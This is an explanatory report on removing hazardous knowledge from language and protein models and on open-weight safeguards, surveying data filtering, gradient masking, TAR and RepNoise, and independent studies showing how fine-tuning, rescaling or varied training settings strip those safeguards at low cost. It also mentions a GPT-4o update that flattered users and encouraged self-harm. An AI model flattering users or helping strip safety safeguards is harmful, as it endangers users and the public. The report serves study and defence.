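Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the *Deep Ignorance* filter for hazardous biology had a recall of 98 percent but a precision of only 44 percent. At those rates, in a collection with 1,000 relevant documents, the filter would miss 20 of them and wrongly remove about 1,250 others.

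Even a filter with perfect scores would not solve the hardest part of the problem, which is that whether information is dangerous can depend on who is asking for it. A detailed account of a software flaw helps both the person repairing it and the person exploiting it, and removing that knowledge from the model withholds it from both.

### Training a model without the material

The main weakness of unlearning is that the knowledge may remain in the model. Filtering the pretraining data avoids this because the model never learns the material. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

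The filter had two stages. The researchers first had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-related biology, then used software to search the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two and stayed in the training data. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled examples could then check the rest and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

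The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. That was 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of those in a final training stage with more specialized material. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5 percent of the documents there.

The team also found a flaw in WMDP, the usual test of weapons-related knowledge. Someone who knows no biology can score 46 percent on its biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Part of a model's score may therefore reflect skill at taking tests. The team dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which a model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

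On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested under the name representation rerouting. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology, though these tests might miss subtler effects of removing a twelfth of the training documents.

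Adding false information did not help further. The team had a model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false documents taught the models enough about the subject to improve their guesses.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behavior. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the difference arises because a model can be rude without special knowledge, while a laboratory technique depends on precise facts found in few documents.

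### How long the ignorance lasts

The team then tried to teach its models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. In earlier studies, such safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. This matters to any organization that adapts a model for its own use without intending to remove its safeguards.

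The attack was still small compared with the original training:

$$\frac{305 \text{ million}}{550 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.06\%$$

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. The *Deep Ignorance* team concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands.

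It expects the text to be the greater obstacle, noting that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. That sum is a poor guide to an attacker's costs, because it also covers test questions and subjects other than biology. But the underlying point is sound. Someone who has already collected accurate instructions for a weapon has less need of a model that has learned them.

A simpler weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such text, so it complements filtering. No combination of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also included an abstract.

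The test is only weak evidence that filtered models could help someone carry out a project, because the team asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand.

### Filtering words and suppressing what remains

If a document about farming contains one paragraph on a dangerous disease, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or discard the entire document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by an independent researcher and a colleague at Anthropic and Stanford, tests filtering individual tokens instead. A classifier judges each token in context, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The software replaces unwanted tokens with a placeholder, and the model is not trained to predict them.

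Researchers used token filtering to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, while trying to preserve biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model would after about one seven-thousandth of the usual training computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little of its ability in biology.

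Removing a model's knowledge of a subject could make it worse at recognizing requests it should refuse, but whether it did depended on the filter. After refusal training, models with the placeholder refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. Models trained on filtered documents often refused both kinds of question.

The study found that document filtering, which is what developers mostly use, was much less durable than token filtering. Its largest model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as one treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. With token filtering, it needed 13 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* had found a gap of more than ten times for document filtering, but it tested answers to questions, while the medical study measured how well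 models predict the text of research papers. A model may learn the style of such papers faster than the facts in them.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds a second defense to filtering. It removes medical documents from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, uses some of them for one step of gradient ascent, which lowers the probability the model assigns to that text. The table shows how many thousands of tokens of medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

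| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1.03 billion | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

Suppression during training made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. Applying RMU afterwards added little. But the amount of text needed for retraining was still tiny, at about 100,000 tokens (the length of a novel) after filtering alone and two million (about 20 novels) after suppression. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models stayed behind the document-filtered models for longer but ended up level with the token-filtered ones.

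### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering depends on labels, and some of them will be wrong in a dataset on the scale of the web. Gradient masking is designed to tolerate such mistakes. The developer reserves a small part of the model for the hazardous subject, trains the model on all the data, and deletes that part after training.

Let $\theta_h$ be the reserved weights and $\theta_g$ all the others. In the version that Shilov and colleagues developed in a program run by Anthropic, a text labeled hazardous changes only the reserved weights:

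$$\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h - \eta\, g_h, \qquad \theta_g \leftarrow \theta_g$$

Here $g_h$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to the reserved weights. For text labeled harmless, the software switches off the reserved weights so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with no clear label can update all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights, $\theta_h$, to zero.

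The rest of the model could still learn from unlabeled hazardous text. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the hazardous subject and leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled. The weights that remained after deletion had learned about as much from 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, less than 1 percent of that number. Once the reserved part had learned some Spanish from the labeled text, training on unlabeled Spanish also changed mostly that part.

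They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, this model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. The method needed about 5 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

Reversing it took 92 million tokens of biology articles, the same as reversing strict filtering. Reversing a filter that removed only articles labeled as biology took 85 million, and reversing RMU took 13 million. These amounts are far larger than those in the medical experiments, probably because the attacked models had to match one trained on the same kind of articles, so the ratios within each study are more informative than the totals.

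Roland and colleagues, including Anthropic researchers, extended the idea to several subjects. They trained a model with 800 million weights and four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A company could switch on the virology module for a vetted vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. The four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. A developer could also delete the hazardous modules before publishing the weights.

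When labels were complete, the modules worked about as well as filtering. When half of the data had no labels, the model without its modules was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for filtering. The model without its modules still had considerable ability in those subjects, though part of it reflects general language skill that helps with any text. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them.

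### Biology models trained without viruses

Developers of specialized biology models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of sentences, have already used filtering in released models. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people. The developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Both models have open weights.

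In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data, which improved some of its abilities with viruses. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the experiment could not establish how much of the ability lost through filtering had returned.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the missing control. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on data that included viral proteins and some on data with those proteins filtered out. One test scored how well the models' rankings of mutations by effect agreed with laboratory measurements, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. From the smallest models to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for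 filtered ones. On other proteins, both improved equally.

The effect was well targeted but uneven. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models had learned best. For some other families, leaving out the data barely changed the predictions about mutations.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins undid the protection, restoring nearly all of the lost performance for under $80 in computing, even for the largest model. Having to find suitable text may slow someone attacking a language model, but most protein sequences are public. Further training on permitted measurements of non-viral proteins also recovered some of the lost ability, which supports the worry that a model can rebuild part of a hazardous skill from related science.

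The researchers withheld their models and fine-tuning code because of the risk of misuse. Their tests measure predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this kind. The researchers suggest that society may need to control access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Their results offer some support for controlling data, since withholding data on particular viral families mostly affected predictions about those families.

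### Larger models that search and reason

The largest language model in these filtering experiments has 6.9 billion weights, and companies now offer much larger ones that can search the web and work through a problem in many steps. In every study that tested the effect of size, filtering worked better in larger models, which supports extrapolating to these commercial ones. The tests went up to 1.8 billion weights for medical text, 3 billion for proteins, and 5 billion for the subjects that Roland and colleagues removed.

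Roland and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A small model gets better at virology papers mainly by getting better at English, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned English, so its further progress depends on learning virology, which a filter can prevent. The trend should continue as long as the remaining text doesn't teach virology.

That condition is harder to meet at a larger scale. If a collection contained a million hazardous documents, a filter that caught 98 percent of them would leave 20,000 in, nearly as many as the 24,453 documents used to build the *Deep Ignorance* word list. Shilov and colleagues also cite research on deliberately planted text, in which the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If accidental leftovers behave the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters.

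Search undermines filtering more directly, because a system that can find and read a paper doesn't need to have learned its contents in training. *Deep Ignorance* counters that a person could run the same search, so the model would add little. This is convincing when the person needs a single fact, but less so when the system can read hundreds of papers, reconcile them and explain the result to a beginner. A company that hosts such a system can restrict what it retrieves, and could open a specialist library only to vetted users, but someone running a downloaded model can connect it to any search tool.

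The experiments give even less guidance about reasoning. They measured how well models predict text or answer short questions, and the *Deep Ignorance* models had not been trained to follow instructions. None of the experiments tested whether a strong reasoning model could work out a missing step from the chemistry and biology it had kept, the possibility that worried Barez and colleagues.

A developer could test this on harmless tasks that require the same skills. It would give some novices a filtered version of a large model and others an unfiltered version, both with search and time to reason, and compare how far each group got. Training two large models would be very expensive, but removable modules could make the test affordable because one training run would provide both versions.

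## Safeguards meant to survive changes to open-weight models

A company that hosts a model can control which documents the model retrieves, block dangerous answers and close the accounts of people who misuse it. If the company publishes the weights instead, other people run the model, and only the safeguards built into the weights are sure to reach them.

### What changes when the weights are public

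Anyone who downloads a model can leave out its filters and train it further. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also accidentally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

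Nobody can recall published weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do that for everyone using its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million monthly downloads from one site alone. It could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone switch to it.

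### Measuring resistance by the attacker's budget

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives when someone changes the model's weights. It is a matter of degree, because enough further training and data will undo any safeguard. A useful measure is how much data, computing and skill an attacker needs to remove the safeguard.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it in terms of time. For a model with weights $\theta$ and an attack $A$, let $\tau(\theta; A)$ be the number of training steps before the model's error on the dangerous task falls to a chosen level. Against a whole class of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, the model's resistance is

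$$\tau_{\mathcal{A}}(\theta) = \inf_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \tau(\theta; A)$$

Only the fastest attack counts, since an attacker needs just one that works. The number of steps depends on which attacks the class includes, so a claim of resistance is meaningless until someone specifies them. The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of the compute an attack needs, because each step takes more compute on a larger model.

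*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) groups people who might modify a model by skill and resources. It distinguishes ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources comparable to the original developer's. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable group willing to share its work, even if most users could not break it themselves.

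### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known attempt to build a durable safeguard is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method. Then the software repeatedly plays the attacker. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, measures how well the safeguard held, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do worse next time. The quantity to minimize is

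$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high if the attack succeeded, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high if the model has lost other abilities.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When the team rewarded the model for making large errors on hazardous text, the model made them only in the first few steps of an attack and then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty about the next word worked better, and the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any step.

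The team applied TAR to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chatbot and tested it against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the chatbot answered correctly, where guessing would score 25.

| Safeguard | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology, average after attack | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
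| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

TAR held up far better than RMU but lowered the model's general-knowledge score by almost 13 points. Its developers acknowledged that it was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning than others.

The average after attack is a poor guide to security because a real attacker would use one of the most effective attacks. If 20 of the 26 attacks had left the model at 28 percent and the other six had raised it to 60 percent, the average would still be about 35 percent.

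### Small changes to the test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the tests of TAR and an older defense, RepNoise, on the models the original teams had published. They ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, varying the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45 percent on hazardous biology. In the rerun, the most successful of the five attempts exceeded 60 percent for each attack. The original tests of RepNoise had fed the training examples to the model in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the most successful of five attempts made the model almost as harmful as one without the defense, at two of the three step sizes they tried.

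Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks succeeded more consistently with a widely used training program than with the original team's own. TAR seemed to work largely by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, and standard techniques for stabilizing training removed most of the protection. An early version of TAR failed even without an attack. The model scored near chance on hazardous biology in the official question format, but above 45 percent when Qi and colleagues put the questions in its usual chat format and graded its written answers. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

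They also found evidence that the knowledge had never been removed. Fine-tuning a TAR-protected model on the material it was supposed to keep largely restored its score on hazardous biology. Fine-tuning a RepNoise-protected model on only 100 harmless examples brought back much of the behavior RepNoise was meant to remove.

Some attacks did become less reliable against TAR, so these results don't show that it is useless. In Che and colleagues' comparison of eight unlearning methods, the best attack had raised TAR's score only to 36 percent. The same safeguard can therefore look almost intact in one competent test and broken in another.

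### Later defenses

Developers often report that their defenses withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best safeguards added after pretraining last only several hundred steps of such training when other researchers test them. Li and colleagues report that *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure*, a 2026 method, is highly resistant, but so far it has been tested mainly by its own developers, using fairly mild retraining.

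The broadest independent comparison is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, software searched for the settings that made the model most helpful with harmful requests without lowering its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. Every model ended up above 0.74 on a scale of harmful helpfulness from 0 to 1. Under the worst attack, the version with TAR did 0.12 better than the undefended model, but before any attack it answered only about 18 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. The benchmark tested whether models kept refusing, so it provides little evidence about models that never learned the hazardous material.

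Some defenses worked much better against a more limited attack. Hossain and colleagues restricted one attack to 64 training steps and used data that was only 2 percent harmful examples. A defense called Booster, retuned for this attack, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. No retuned defense kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength version of the attack. Such a defense may be worth having against careless users, as long as nobody presents it as protection against determined ones.

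One newer safeguard, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested SEAM and TAR and found them vulnerable to simple methods. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) examines a way to rearrange a model's weights so that the model gives the same answers but learns more slowly. An attacker who recognizes the rearrangement may be able to reverse it.

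### Does missing knowledge make a model slow to learn?

The most durable safeguard so far came from leaving hazardous biology out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*. Rosati, who also led the work on RepNoise, and colleagues dispute that the missing knowledge explains this result. They point out that two sets of weights can give identical answers and still respond very differently to training.

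Suppose part of a model multiplies two weights, $a$ and $b$. If both are 1, the product is 1, and it is also 1 if $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$. A training step moves each weight in proportion to the other one, so it changes the product by an amount proportional to

$$a^2 + b^2$$

That is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The two versions hold the same information, but a step of the same size moves the second about 50 times as far.

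Rosati and colleagues similarly rescaled the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their answers, then briefly fine-tuned them on some of the WMDP biology questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Questions used for fine-tuning | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |
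| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3 | 54.0 |

Their conclusion that filtering may contribute little or nothing to tamper resistance is stronger than the table supports. In the last column, which is the better measure of recovered knowledge, the filtered model remained six points behind the unfiltered model it was compared with, even though only the filtered model had been rescaled in a way that helped it learn. The attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and results varied by several points between runs.

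They are right on a narrower point that matters to regulators, which is that showing a model lacks some knowledge does not show that it will be slow to acquire it. They construct an artificial model that contains no information about a task yet learns it in a single step. The second row also suggests how a developer could make a model look resistant in a test without removing anything.

### How long a price barrier lasts

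Even the best safeguards are cheap to break. The online post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the computing cost of the longest *Deep Ignorance* attack at about $200, and Casper and colleagues think such attacks may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker also needs suitable text and some engineering skill, though the post argues that AI agents are making the skill easier to obtain.

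Computing costs fall every year, so a safeguard that is expensive to break today will become cheaper to break. If costs fall by a factor of $r$ each year, a safeguard that must still cost an attacker at least $B$ after $T$ years has to cost, today,

$$C = B\,r^{T}$$

If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, a safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to break now for that cost to stay above $10,000 for three years. This is more than 100 times the $200 estimate. The post also uses a factor of 4.2, which includes better training methods and gives about $740,000. That figure is less certain, because methods that reduce the cost of training a new model may not reduce the cost of fine-tuning an existing one as much.

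Much depends on whether larger models are harder to attack, which the post treats as unknown. The DETER experiments by Glarou and Jaggi offer some evidence. Their largest model had about nine times as many weights as their smallest. Undoing the safeguard in the largest model took slightly less text than in the smallest with document filtering alone, but more than five times as much with suppression added. The computation needed to process each token also grows roughly with the number of weights, so the attack took about seven times as much computation with filtering alone and nearly fifty times as much with suppression. If that trend continued, the computation required could be a real barrier to attacking large models, but the largest model in these experiments had only about a billion weights.

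### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove its safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous the model would be without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The imagined attacker had expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

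The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost nothing, and it kept its general abilities. Next, the team trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using expert material and practice with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises in a simulated environment.

The most dangerous versions did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than an open-weight model with web browsing from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public,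 and published the weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but the comparison with other open models was, if anything, unfavorable to gpt-oss, because the team did not fine-tune the others for harm. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because it depends on where OpenAI drew the line for "High" risk and on the best training methods and search tools of 2025. People can keep attacking the same weights for years with better tools.

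The tests also suggest that mild filtering may do little to reduce a model's biology capability. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets in pretraining, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no public evidence that leading developers of open models rigorously tested what their models could do with the safeguards removed. It notes that Meta generally did not publish measurements of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

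Developers may run tests that they don't publish. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, says it first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings because of the risk of misuse. It then widened access, including through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release lets a developer find problems while it can still correct them, but this protection ends once the weights are published.

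Z.AI also helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026 with Concordia AI, a safety organization. The framework calls for testing models under harmful fine-tuning before release and judging them by the most dangerous version someone could make. Its short account of GLM-5.3 gives no results from such a test. The framework describes tamper resistance as a central unsolved problem and filtering as one of the strongest defenses available, though not sufficient.

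### The dispute over open release

Advocates of open release argue that the risk of releasing a model should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do. If another open model or a library gives the same help, withholding the weights prevents little harm. Running and fine-tuning the largest models also takes a lot of equipment, which prevents some misuse by lone amateurs.

They also point to the benefits of open models. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and check its developer's claims, as many unlearning experiments required. Hospitals can run a model without sending patient data to another company, and speakers of languages that large firms neglect can adapt one. Security teams can run one on their own systems during an attack. Smaller firms and poorer countries get an alternative to a few powerful suppliers. Z.AI has a commercial interest in this argument,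 but its framework cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for governments, which accepts that the benefits may outweigh the additional risk.

Critics reply that the additional risk can't be reversed if the developer is wrong. A company can watch for misuse of a model it hosts and respond, but it may never learn of misuse once it has published the model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the most capable closed ones by only six to 12 months, so a dangerous ability in a hosted model could soon be available without controls.

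Small additions can also accumulate. If each of ten releases is 5 percent more capable than the last at some dangerous task, the total increase is

$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 63\%$$

A developer who compares each model only with the previous one could approve all ten. This is a weakness in how people apply the advocates' argument, and a regulator could address it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do without AI.

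The two sides disagree most about models near the frontier. Advocates of open release have the better case when a model is well behind what is already public, because attackers gain little even if every safeguard fails. If a model would give novices substantial new help with a weapon, the benefits to research and competition would have to outweigh an irreversible danger. Durable safeguards would make that choice easier, but none is yet trusted enough to settle it.

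### Where policy relies on durable safeguards

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence of the risks and be ready to act if they grew. This approach assumes that officials will recognize a dangerous model before its release, since later restrictions would not retrieve copies already downloaded. It does not assume that safeguards survive tampering. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 document from NIST, the US standards agency, as an early suggestion that durable safeguards might be a way to manage open models.

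California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, came closer to requiring such safeguards. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. This included versions that someone else had fine-tuned with less than $10 million of computing. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down, but only the copies they controlled, so those who published their models' weights could have complied. But a developer who wanted to publish a dangerous model would have needed either safeguards that could withstand an attack costing millions of dollars or a good argument that it had still taken reasonable care. OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss, showing that the model was not seriously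 dangerous even without safeguards, would have suited the bill's requirements much better.

Negligence law may create a similar duty without a new statute. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse, and easy tampering is now foreseeable. A court would still have to decide whether any available precaution would have made a difference.

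According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice expects safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks and requires developers of the most capable open models to evaluate those models, test them under attack and report serious incidents. A developer can run the tests before release but may have no way of knowing about incidents afterwards. Someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks can become legally responsible as its new provider. This rule makes sense for a company selling an adapted model, but it does little about an anonymous person who removes the safeguards and uploads the result.

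China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, asks developers and open-source communities to warn users of risks and specify prohibited uses. These measures depend on cooperation, so they don't need durable safeguards, but they won't stop a determined attacker. Tse and colleagues go further in their framework. They advise developers to treat a capability as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a hosted one, and to postpone release if a model crosses certain limits. This leaves a margin for safeguards that fail, but the framework doesn't specify its size.

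### What a claim of resistance must state

Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't promise that nobody can open the safe, and a buyer knows what the rating covers. For a regulator to use a claim of tamper resistance in the same way, the claim has to specify:

- **The model and the ability.** This means the exact weights tested, the ability that the safeguard restricts, and the score above which that ability becomes dangerous. The score should come from several question formats and include written answers.
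- **The attacker's budget.** The claim should give limits on data, computing cost and skill, along with whether the attacker has the removed material, other AI models to help, or access to search tools.
- **The permitted changes.** Fine-tuning is only one of them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal activity more cheaply, without training it at all. People can also compress a model or merge it with another.
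- **The search for an attack.** The claim should state how many attempts the testers made, whether they repeated them with different random orders of the data, and what the single best attempt achieved.
- **The cost to the model.** A safeguard that leaves a model barely able to hold a conversation is not protecting a useful product. An attack that destroys the model's other abilities is not much of a success either.
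- **The testers and the date.** People who did not build the safeguard should do the testing, with time to study how it works. The claim also needs an expiry date, because attacks improve and computing gets cheaper.

The number of attempts matters more than it may seem. Suppose testers choose 40 attack settings at random and all of them fail. With 95 percent confidence, they can conclude only that fewer than about 7 percent of such settings work. If the true share were just under that limit, an attacker who tried another 40 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding one:

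$$1 - (1 - 0.072)^{40} \approx 0.95$$

A usable claim might therefore read: "In 500 attempts by an outside team, fine-tuning with up to 10 million tokens of public text and $5,000 of computing never raised the model's score above 35 percent." A regulator could compare this with the budgets of the people it worries about. If they include a professional team willing to publish its results, $5,000 is too little. If the claim covers only fine-tuning, the regulator also needs to know what the model can do with a good search tool and unchanged weights.

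## Rules that still work if removal stays unreliable

Regulators can still write rules that protect people even if they cannot rely on unlearning or on safeguards that survive tampering. One way to judge such a rule is to ask whether it would still protect anyone if unlearning failed completely. A ban on collecting a phone number would, but an order to make a model unlearn the number would not, because the order has no effect unless unlearning works.

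### Duties before training

Data that a developer never trains on does not have to be removed later, so duties that apply before training are the most dependable, provided that someone can tell what is in the data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training data, but the value of these records depends on their detail. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), a consultation draft from the French regulator CNIL, would have required developers who copy web pages to keep the address of each one. In its January 2026 guidance, CNIL dropped that requirement and asks instead for sufficient documentation of sources. It mentions an index of addresses, like the one for the public web archive Common Crawl, as one way to help people find their pages.

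Without such an index, Edda Varley may not be able to find out whether a developer copied her web page, and a novelist may not be able to show that the data included a pirated copy of a book. A legislature could encourage developers to keep better records by presuming that a developer without them used any work it could easily have collected.

People can also object in advance. The CNIL encourages lists of people whose data developers must skip when they scrape the web, similar to the opt-outs copyright holders use. Its 2024 draft also recommended a pause between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people could object while deletion was still easy. According to *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, the regulator considers the pause good practice when the data are sensitive.

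These duties burden developers most, through storage, filtering and delay. Filtering can take little computation. The *Deep Ignorance* filter for hazardous biology used less than 1 percent as much as training. The duties also burden authors and private individuals, who have to learn that an opt-out exists and use it.

Opt-outs fail mainly because of copies. A novelist can block AI developers from one website but cannot control pirate sites or fans who post long quotations. An opt-out should therefore cover the work itself, so developers have to search for it wherever it appears. Even then, the opt-out would not affect models already in service.

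### Models built for deletion

A developer can also plan for deletion when designing a model. The simplest measure is to save a checkpoint before adding data that may have to be deleted. If that data makes up the last tenth of training, a deletion means repeating at most a tenth of the work. Experts at the roundtable that Gray and Smith summarized suggested training a base model on safe information first and adding riskier material afterwards. This works for a licensed archive that the developer knows it may lose, but it does little for Edda, whose page is one of billions in the ordinary web text that the model trains on first.

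*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using separable modules. It started with a public model of 7 billion weights, kept that model fixed, and trained a separate module, called an expert, on each of seven further collections, such as news, code and creative writing. A small component called a router decides which experts process each token. An owner can train an expert without sharing the data, and can later withdraw the expert. This also removes the data's influence, because the other experts were never trained on it.

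The combined model averaged 52.4 on a broad set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected its other abilities. A smaller version with four experts scored 47.8, while a conventional model trained on all the same data at once scored 51.5 with about twice the computation and 46.3 with equal computation. Making a collection deletable therefore need not reduce performance much.

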